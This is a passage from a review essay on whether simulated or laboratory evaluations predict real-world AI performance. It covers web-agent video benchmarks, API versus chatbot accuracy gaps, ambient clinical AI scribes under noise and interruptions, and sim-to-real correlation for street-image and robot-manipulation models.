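All three conditions use local imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, although Chen and colleagues call the streamed condition "online". The website and the correct final result stay the same across conditions, and a program checks whether the agent has reached that result. In the table, "lost" and "gained" are the numbers of tasks whose outcome changed between recorded and streamed video.

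| Model | Text | Recorded | Streamed | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.0% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 20 | 19 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 92.0% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 21 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.0% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 27 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 23 | 20 |
| qwen3.5-27b | 74.5% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 27 | 26 |
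| Average | 86.1% | 64.2% | 63.4% | | |

The drop of about 22 points from text to video combines the difficulty of finding the right object with any harm from irrelevant ones, so it doesn't measure distraction alone. In the video, the agent has to pick out the evidence it needs, such as which tortillas are on the counter, from among many irrelevant objects. The text condition supplies that information directly.

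Streaming the video made little difference to the totals. Qwen3.5-27b completed 83 tasks with recorded video and 82 with streamed video, but 53 of its 200 outcomes differed. Its relative robustness between the two conditions is 0.99. Its flip rate is 33%, because it failed 27 of the 83 tasks it completed with recorded video when the video was streamed.

Run-to-run chance could explain all 53 changes, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. If a model completes a task with probability *p* in both conditions, then:

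chance that the two outcomes differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.84 or 0.16, this is about 27%, or 54 tasks in 200. So if qwen3.5-27b had an 84% chance of success on some tasks and a 16% chance on the rest, about 54 outcomes would change even if streaming had no effect.

Streaming may still help with some tasks and hurt with others. On 15 of the tasks, something that appears later in the video makes the agent's earlier choice wrong. Across the six models, streaming turned 17 successes on these tasks into failures and 7 failures into successes. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because all six models attempted the same 15 tasks. The overall effect of streaming on qwen3.5-27b is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.5 to +6.5 points.

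EgoUseBench found a much clearer effect in a further test, which compared making a new request while the agent was working with making it after the agent had finished, on the same 98 tasks. DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 tasks only when the request came during the work, and on 6 only when it came afterwards. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In 20 of the 26 failures after a late request, the agent had found everything the person now wanted but left something extra in the result, usually an earlier choice. For example, it saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts, then added the tutorial on operating the iron requested next, but never removed the first lesson. Late requests also left the agent with fewer steps, though it still had steps left when it stopped in the ironing task.

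### The same questions in a programming interface and a chatbot

Most benchmark scores come from questions that software sends directly to a model through a programming interface, or API, whereas most people use a chatbot app or website. In the study that applied Schmuckler's three dimensions to language models, Wang and colleagues kept the content and task the same and changed only the context. Between March and May 2026, they asked seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions through both the API and the chatbot, five times each. They turned off memory and personalisation, opened a new browser session for every question and submitted it both ways within seconds.

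The nine benchmarks covered subjects such as science, arithmetic, common sense and social bias. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the chatbots than through the API, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the chatbots, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped the most, and its score in ChatGPT was lower than the older GPT-5.3 Instant's score through the API.

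One benchmark accounts for much of the average gap. It presents two opposite versions of a personal dispute and checks whether the model sides with the storyteller both times. The chatbots scored 11.9 points lower on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower. Without this benchmark, the average gap is about 2.4 points.

Some pairs of systems changed places:

| Benchmark | System | API | Chatbot |
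|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The rank correlation between API and chatbot scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on a test where all scores fell between about 92% and 96%. Systems with scores this close would probably also change rank between two sets of API runs, so the low correlation doesn't show how much testing through chatbots changed the ranking.

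Answers also varied more in the chatbots. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande in ChatGPT, the figure was only 77.5%, so 22.5% of outcomes differed between runs under the same conditions. That is close to the 26.5% that changed for qwen3.5-27b in EgoUseBench, although the systems and tasks are very different.

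Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' results by changing the API's settings. Chatbots add hidden instructions to each conversation, so the researchers added published approximations of them to the API questions. Consistency fell almost to the chatbots' level, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These averages ignore the direction of each gap, which makes them larger than 3.4.) Changing the randomness of the answers had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests.

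The remaining explanations are hard to check from outside. A company may run a different version of the model in its chatbot, send some questions to another model, or filter the answers. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that both routes led to the same model, so a difference between models may explain part of the gap.

None of the tests involved images, sound or attachments. The gap could be larger for images, because an app may shrink or compress them before the model receives them. In WearVQA, higher resolution alone helped one model and hurt another. A matched test with images would have to send the same files through both routes.

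### Why live tests are hard to repeat

Websites change quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from *Mind2Web*, which was about two years old, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. Even when a task still works, prices, page layouts and server faults may differ between runs. Pages also vary by location, since sites in the European Union may have to show cookie banners that visitors elsewhere don't see.

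Repeating runs to average out these differences is expensive. According to Princeton HAL's *Browser Use*, one run of Online-Mind2Web using Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. Five runs in each of two conditions would cost nearly $16,000. With SeeAct, the same model cost $246 per run and scored 36.7%, compared with 40.0% with Browser Use.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, WebJudge, lists a task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. For the same attempts by Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, the success rate was 56.3% with human judges, 59.7% with WebJudge running on GPT-4o, and 47.3% with WebJudge running on o4-mini.

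A judge can get the success rate nearly right while misjudging many attempts, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. It wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14, so the success rate was off by only 4.7 points. The errors don't cancel in a flip rate, which compares verdicts on pairs of attempts. If a judge is wrong 14% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give different verdicts on 24% of pairs that really had the same outcome. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes on the same task. A program that checks the final state, as in EgoUseBench, avoids this problem but needs access to the website's data.

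### The rules in Emergence WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks and the ways in which developers had run them. Their revised benchmark has 535 tasks and fixes many of the conditions that had varied:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates pass | A hotel stay in January 2024 | A script sets dates a fixed number of days ahead |
| The answer depends on the time | Locksmiths "open now" | The task names an hour, such as 10:00 |
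| Agents switch websites | A recipe from any site | The task names the site, and using another counts as failure |
| Pages differ by country | Sports missing from a homepage | Testers run the agent from a US address |
| Sites block automated visitors | A puzzle that only people should solve | A person may solve it, and the agent may retry after outside faults only |
| Success is vague | A "highly rated" hotel | Two people judge each attempt by written criteria |

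They also recommend publishing a video or full set of screenshots for each attempt and reporting how long it took. With these rules, the two judges agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator's success ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, so the choice of sites strongly affects the overall score. Several of the researchers work at Emergence AI, the company behind Operator's competitor Agent-E, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

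Tasks will still become impossible as websites change. Akkil and colleagues would remove such tasks and recalculate every earlier score, which shrinks the benchmark but keeps comparisons with older agents exact. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, instead plan to replace outdated tasks in their set of 1,550 with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark the same size, but old and new scores then cover different tasks. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, publishes human verdicts for individual tasks, so developers who can run only some of the tasks can compare agents on those.

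These rules can't keep a website the same between runs. To compare two agents, testers can run them at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did with their questions, so that both are likely to get the same version of the site.

Some of the benchmark's rules also make it less like ordinary use. It can count an attempt as a success even when the agent gets stuck on a puzzle, whereas a customer would have to step in or give up. Testing from a US address avoids many cookie banners, which are among the most common naturally occurring distractions for people in Europe. A developer with European customers would need to run the test separately from a European address.

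## AI scribes in clinics: simulated consultations and daily use

An *ambient AI scribe* records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Many clinics already use one every day. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 556 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin had a scribe, which had drafted 208,447 notes.

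Many scribes use a chain of separate models, not one multimodal model. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes a process in which one model transcribes the speech, further software works out who said what, and a language model writes a draft from the transcript. The clinician then corrects and signs the draft. A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. If the software attributes the doctor's question "Any chest pain?" to the patient, the note may record chest pain.

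Some newer scribes use a multimodal model. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested one that used both video and audio while pharmacists reviewed simulated patients' medicines. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 details, some perhaps because two packages looked alike.

Disturbances in a consulting room include companions answering for the patient, nurses coming in, equipment humming, and people speaking with accents or through masks. Small talk is harder to classify. A story about a weekend's gardening is irrelevant to a sore throat but may explain a sore back, so a tester can't call it a distractor without knowing what the note should contain.

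### Noise added to 272 consultations

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how background noise affects AI-written notes by comparing different versions of the same 272 simulated consultations. They added either steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or other people's speech to the recordings. Whisper transcribed every version, and a Qwen3 model turned each transcript into a structured note with the same settings. GPT-5.2 then scored the notes from 1 to 5 against lists of facts that physicians had checked. They call a note unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, for example because it left out a warning sign or gave a wrong number.

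| Signal-to-noise ratio | Unsafe notes, steady noise | Unsafe notes, background speech |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 decibels | 27.2% | 66.9% |
| 10 decibels | 25.7% | 78.7% |
| 5 decibels | 40.4% | 91.5% |

The mildest steady noise doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74, yet it raised the word error rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The word error rate counts all words equally, even though a few words determine most of the clinical meaning. In one consultation, a patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. In another, the recogniser dropped the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash".

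Background speech did far more harm. One transcript about a sore ankle gained a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). This resembles the neighbour's "two" ending up in the café reminder, although the recogniser may have generated these words itself rather than picked them up from the background speech.

These rates don't apply directly to a clinic. Jiang and colleagues tested a scribe they had built themselves, and the background speech ran through the whole consultation, whereas a nurse's interruption may last a minute. As with other mixed clips, the speakers didn't raise their voices over the noise.

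They also tried to fix this at 5 decibels by deleting any safety-critical statement that had no exact supporting quotation in the transcript. The share of unsafe notes fell from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech and from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise. The check can't catch a statement based on a transcription error, because the faulty transcript supports it.

### Companions, interruptions and dialect

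In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) varied the conversation instead of the noise. Staff at a Dutch hospital acted out five scripts for each of two specialties in a soundproof room, and the researchers played the recordings to three commercial scribes. Clinicians scored each part of the notes from 1 to 5 against a summary two physicians had written beforehand.

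| Consultation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.98 |
| Companion joins in | 4.09 |
| Nurse interrupts and the visit ends early | 4.14 |
| Patient keeps digressing | 4.18 |
| Patient speaks Gronings, a regional dialect | 3.77 |

None of the three conversational disturbances lowered the scribes' average score. The interrupted visit was shorter, so its note had less to cover, but the digressing patient added a lot of irrelevant material and the scribes still scored slightly higher than on the standard visit. Each condition had only one script per specialty, so small differences mean little. Scores differed more between the two specialties than between any two conditions, averaging 4.36 for ear, nose and throat and 3.68 for cancer surgery. A good average can also hide a serious omission. In the cancer version of the digressing consultation, one scribe left out the scans needed to find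 how far the disease had spread.

Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated six products on each type of disturbance separately. All six were "excellent" with background noise, but one was poor with interruptions and two were poor with multiple speakers. The noise rating apparently means that the scribes kept non-speech sounds out of the note. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the results of Jiang and colleagues, since a scribe could keep out every such sound and still mishear a dose because of the noise.

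The largest comparison of AI scribes with people comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave the same recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Information missing from the recordings can't explain the difference, since both groups used the same ones.

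Two visits had accented speech, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask. Federal Practitioner, a trade magazine, reports wider gaps between clinicians and scribes in the noise and mask visits. But each visit was about a different medical problem and had no clean version, so noise may not explain the difference, as with WearVox's quiet and noisy recordings.

### What counts as an error

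In simulated consultations, researchers know what was said, but they still have to decide which departures from it matter. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much that decision affects the result. They ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, two of which received audio and one transcripts. AI models searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and two further AI reviews tried to refute each one. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

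Some errors did not come from misheard speech. Two scribes' notes on telephone consultations described physical examinations, which could not have taken place. Other notes contained invented patient identities, partly because the scribes had no patient records.

On a sample of the material, Fox and colleagues used the same reviewing model but replaced its strict instruction about what to accept as an error with a lenient one. The share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but one of them judged nine suspected errors that the model had rejected to be real. The 31.3% is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to the full rate.

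The choice of standard also affects which errors seem most common. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played simulated consultations to five scribes and found that omissions made up 76.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues put the share at 23.1%. Error rates from different studies therefore can't show whether one clinic's noise is worse than another's. A matched comparison is safer. GPT-5.2 may have been too strict or too lenient with the notes from Jiang and colleagues' test, but it applied the same standard to the clean and noisy versions.

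### Randomised trials in working clinics

Two randomised trials appeared in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Afshar, Baumann and colleagues followed 66 practitioners in Wisconsin for 24 weeks. All 66 eventually got the scribe, but they started in three waves in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

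| | Los Angeles | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Microsoft DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| Time on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less; DAX: no clear change | About 20 minutes less per day |
| Exhaustion or burnout | DAX: 0.32 points lower; Nabla: 0.23 lower (scale of 0 to 4) | 0.44 points lower (scale of 1 to 5) |
| Accuracy | Physicians noticed significant errors "occasionally" | Sampled notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 |

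Nabla's effect on exhaustion was not quite statistically significant. Participants also knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers about burnout. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) reports that a third trial, in which clinicians switched between two scribes, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 69.1% less time on documentation when they used a scribe in simulated visits, a much larger reduction than in the Los Angeles trial. Physicians in that trial used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it had cut documentation time by 69.1% in those visits and not at all in the rest, the total would have fallen by 0.295 × 69.1%, or about 20%. The measured fall was 9.5% (95% confidence interval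 1.8% to 17.2%), so limited use explains some of the gap but probably not all. The two studies also measured documentation time differently, and physicians may have used the scribe mainly for visits with short notes.

The result also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an emergency department pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

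### Errors that leave no trace

The trials covered real patients, rooms and interruptions, and they included the clinician's corrections, which most simulations leave out. However, they usually lacked an independent record of what the note should have said. If a patient mentions an allergy and the draft omits it, the omission is noticed only if the clinician remembers the remark or someone checks the draft against a saved recording.

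In Taylor and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 draft notes on their own patients. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and, in 5.3%, an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The 18% is probably too low, because the physicians checked the drafts against their memory of the visit and would have missed omissions of anything they had forgotten.

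Automatic checking doesn't solve this problem. A language model appears to have graded the Wisconsin team's sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models are much better at checking what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it leaves out.

A log of clinicians' edits can also be misleading. Suppose a scribe makes 10 errors per 100 notes in quiet rooms and 20 in noisy ones. Clinicians correct 8 of the 10 in quiet rooms, but in noisy rooms they are busier and correct only 8 of the 20. The log contains 8 corrections per 100 notes in both settings, so noise seems harmless, but the errors left in the signed notes have risen from 2 to 12.

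The signed note matters more to patients than the draft, so tests should include the clinician who edits it. A scribe that makes obvious mistakes may lead to better signed notes than one that makes fewer but more plausible mistakes. Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on notes after editing.

Clinicians choose when to use a scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that clinicians in one emergency department used a scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible visits, mostly for less urgent cases and patients who didn't need an interpreter. An error rate from those visits would leave out many of the cases that are hardest for a scribe. When a visit does involve an interpreter, the scribe can copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found in simulated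 consultations.

### A field study of noise and side talk

No field study appears to isolate the effect of noise or side talk on scribes' notes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies, which found that the studies rarely reported room noise or microphone position. This makes it hard to fill the gap by reanalysing their data. Only four of the 52 were randomised trials.

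A study could isolate the effect of noise by recording a random sample of real consultations in two ways at once. The scribe's usual phone would lie on the desk, and the doctor, the patient and any companion would each wear a small microphone near the mouth. The same scribe would then write one note from the phone recording and another from the close recordings, which contain the same words with much less room noise. People would prepare the answer key from the close recordings.

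To test the effect of side talk, a clinician would mark passages that have no bearing on the patient's care, such as a nurse asking about another patient. The scribe should then process the recording at least twice with those passages and at least twice without them, to allow for chance. All the runs should take place close together in time because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, a vendor can change its scribe without notice.

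Such a study needn't be large. Suppose that in 10% of consultations only the note from the phone recording has a serious error, and in 5% only the note from the close recording does. About 470 consultations would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than the 7,966 notes the Wisconsin team sampled.

To include clinicians' corrections in the test, the researchers could randomly give the clinician one of the two drafts to edit, then check the signed note against the answer key. Half the drafts would come from the phone as usual, so no clinician would receive a worse draft than in ordinary care. The recordings would need stricter protection than the notes, and patients would have to agree to let researchers keep them. Only 22 patients declined the scribe in the Wisconsin trial, but more might object to a stored recording.

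## Street images and robots: whether simulated disturbances predict real ones

Researchers rarely test the same voice assistant or AI scribe both in the laboratory and where people use it, but they have made that comparison for models that label street photographs and models that control robot arms.

A laboratory score might predict the level of performance in real conditions, the size of the drop that a disturbance causes, or the ranking of several models. It can predict one of these correctly and not the others. Suppose a robot puts cups away in 80% of simulated trials, and in 70% when the simulated table is cluttered. On a real table, it succeeds 60% of the time without clutter and 50% with it. The simulation overestimated the level by 20 points but predicted the drop exactly. If a second robot succeeds 75% of the time with simulated clutter and 45% with real clutter, the simulation also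 ranked the two robots wrongly. The ranking is enough for choosing between the robots, but whether either is good enough for a kitchen depends on the level.

### Measuring the match

Most studies measure the match with the *Pearson correlation*, *r*. If *x* is a model's laboratory score, *y* is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

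The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. It doesn't measure the match in level, because subtracting 20 points from every real score leaves *r* unchanged. A high correlation can also hide a mistake about which model is best:

| Model | Laboratory score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66% |
| B | 76% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 26% |

The averages are 62% and 54%, so *r* = 1,336 ÷ √(1,544 × 1,184), or about 0.99. A buyer who relied on the laboratory scores would still choose A, although B does better in real conditions. The correlation is high because C scores far below A and B in both columns, and it is −1 when C is left out.

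Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). A pair of models has a rank violation if the laboratory puts the two in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real scores:

rank violation = |real score of one − real score of the other| if the order is wrong, otherwise 0
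MMRV = the average, over all models, of each model's largest rank violation

In the example, A and B each have a largest violation of 4 points and C has none, so the MMRV is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7 points. Studies usually report this as 0.027. A rank correlation would be 0.5 whether A and B were 4 or 40 points apart, but the MMRV would be ten times as large at 40 points. The MMRV can therefore be low even when some models change places, as long as their real scores are close.

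### Synthetic weather and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared edited street photographs with photographs taken in bad weather. It tested segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. These are not language models, and the study covers corruptions rather than distractors.

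The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Agnihotri and colleagues applied 15 synthetic corruptions, including blur, noise, snow and fog, to other Cityscapes photographs, using the third of five strength levels. They then tested the models on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. For each type of object, they divided the area where the model's label and the correct label overlapped by the area covered by either label.

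| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That goes too far, given the results for single conditions. Synthetic fog predicted poorly which models would cope with real fog, and synthetic frost, which lays a picture of frost over the street, apparently predicted this better. Without the real photographs, nobody would have had reason to choose frost to represent fog. The poor match for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

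Visual realism was also a poor guide to how well simulated disturbances predicted real ones. Synthetic snow had the strongest correlation, although it looks different from real snow to a person. The correlations are uncertain because the study lists only 26 models for Cityscapes, many of them closely related. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation for fog could be anywhere from about zero to 0.65.

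The correlations also compare models' scores under disturbance, not how far those scores fall from the ones on unedited pictures. A model that is good at labelling streets will tend to score well on both edited pictures and real bad weather, even if the edits don't resemble the weather. To find out how much the corruptions add to the prediction, researchers could check whether scores on the unedited pictures predict the ACDC scores equally well.

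### SIMPLER: the same robot tasks in simulation and reality

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick coke can", and produces a robot's movements. Many of these models start out as multimodal language models. Testing them on a real robot is slow because a person has to put the objects back after each attempt.

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes, for models trained on data from real robots. They adjusted the simulated arm until commands recorded from the real arm moved it along the same path. They put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the colours of the real objects and arm. The table shows six models' success at picking up a drink can.

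| Model | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| RT-2-X | 78.7% | 90.7% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| RT-1-X | 56.7% | 76.0% |
| Octo-Base | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| RT-1, start of training | 2.7% | 13.3% |

The correlation is 0.976 and the MMRV is 0.031, both very good. But the simulation underestimated five of the six models by 11 to 21 points, and it put the top three in reverse order. Among those three, the correlation is −0.93. As in the example with A, B and C, the weak models account for most of the agreement between simulated and real results.

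The simulation could be used to identify the bad models but not to choose among the good ones. The reversal may be partly chance, since the top three succeeded in 64, 68 and 69 of 75 real trials. But chance can't easily explain why the fully trained RT-1 was 15 points better than the partly trained one in SIMPLER, when the real trials are compatible with it being at most about 3 points better.

More realistic scenery didn't always improve the match. In tests with three models opening and closing drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 both in plain simulation and with a real background. Also matching the drawer's colours raised it to 0.142, and then matching the arm's colours lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suggest that a scene that mixes realistic and unrealistic parts can confuse a model more than one that is unrealistic throughout.

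### Whether SIMPLER predicts the size of a drop

Li and colleagues also changed the scene in five ways and compared the effects with those in earlier experiments on a real table. They made this comparison for two versions of RT-1, one trained on randomly altered images. The figures are average changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| What changed | Ordinary RT-1, simulated | Ordinary RT-1, real | Altered-image RT-1, simulated | Altered-image RT-1, real |
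|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table surface | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The simulated effect of distracting objects was within about 3 points of the real one for both versions. This result is encouraging for distraction tests, but it comes from two versions of one old model. For the ordinary version, the simulation underestimated the effect of a new table surface by more than half, even though the correlation across the five changes was 0.831.

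The simulated figures also don't show whether success rose or fell. The separate results show that new lighting raised the ordinary version's success at picking up the can from 92% to 96%, but the table lists this only as a change of 4 points. New lighting also helped on the other task, moving one object near another. A simulated gain could therefore appear to match a real loss of the same size.

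A stronger test is to make a prediction before running the real trials. In SIMPLER's simulations, Octo-Base's success at picking up the can ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. This suggested that changing a real arm's appearance would affect Octo-Base more. Li and colleagues then covered a real arm in gift wrap, and success fell from 29.3% to 0% for Octo-Base and from 76.0% to 52.0% for RT-1-X. The prediction held in relative terms, since RT-1-X kept 68% of its original success rate and Octo-Base kept none, but the losses in percentage points were similar (24.0 and 29.3).

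Another team found SIMPLER less dependable. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates trials on real robots, reports that how closely simulated results match real ones depends on the model. Open-π0, for example, did very badly at moving an eggplant to a sink in simulation but often succeeded with the real robot, so a developer who screened models in simulation would have rejected it.

### Which disturbances a simulator gets right

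*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compared three simulators with a real robot. Five newer models attempted up to nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of disturbance, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The table gives the rank correlation between the simulated and real results.

| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
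| Blur, contrast or lighting | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Objects in new positions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reworded instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects to handle | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real-world ranking exactly when instructions were reworded, but was unrelated to it when the visuals changed. Researchers therefore need to check a simulator separately for each kind of disturbance.

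These rank correlations are all imprecise. With five models, a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each model had only about 45 real trials per disturbance. With that many trials, two equally good models that succeed half the time would differ by more than 10 percentage points about a third of the time, so even a perfect simulator would often disagree with the real trials.

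The same study checked whether the simulators showed the same weaknesses as the real robot. For each model, it scored disturbances from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). On the real robot, the average scores were 0.01 for visual changes, 0.24 for reworded instructions, 0.68 for new positions and 1 for unfamiliar objects. REALM gave the same order, with 0, 0.47, 0.64 and 1, but in VLA-Arena new positions were the most harmful. The scale doesn't show how far performance dropped, because the calculation includes no undisturbed condition and the most harmful disturbance scores 1 whether it lowers performance by 5 points more than the mildest or by 50.

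*MANIGUARD* (2026), a test of robot safety, similarly found that simulation predicted how models ranked better than it predicted their actual rates. Three models handled objects in matched simulated and real scenes, with 30 trials in each condition. Both settings ranked the models identically in all four comparisons. The direction of the change from familiar to altered scenes also matched in every case but one, where the real rate was already as low as it could go. But the simulated and real rates of safety violations had a correlation of only 0.09, so simulation didn't show how often violations would happen on a real robot. It could still reveal a specific hazard, since one model knocked over an object before opening a drawer in both settings.

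### LIBERO-Plus: altered scenes and added objects

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on many more disturbances than would be easy to arrange around a real robot. They made 10,030 altered versions of tasks from LIBERO, an existing simulated benchmark. This table shows results from the initial tests for three of the models.

| Model | Original | New camera view | New starting pose | New lighting | New layout | Reworded instruction |
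|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |

The models scored within 3 points of one another in the original scenes but up to 55 points apart with a new camera view, so the original scores were almost no help in predicting which model would fail.

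"New layout" includes both adding irrelevant objects and moving the object that the robot should pick up. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, added objects barely affected five of the ten models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target caused large drops in performance. They suggest that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than what it looked like. Such a model can ignore a distractor simply because it reaches for the same place whatever else is on the table.

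OpenVLA-OFT's results with reworded instructions have a similar explanation. Some of the rewordings added irrelevant remarks, so they tested verbal distraction. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried on with the original task. A model that doesn't use its instructions won't be affected by distractions in them. A distraction test therefore needs some items in which a change in the relevant information changes the right action.

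Fei and colleagues also combined disturbances in pairs. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than it would have if the two disturbances had acted independently, unlike the voice agents in τ-Voice.

All these results come from simulation, so they show which weaknesses a developer should look for on a real robot, but not how severe those weaknesses will be. Scores have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026), published in October, reports 87.8% across the altered scenes and 98.2% in the original ones.

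### RoboArena: real robots at seven universities

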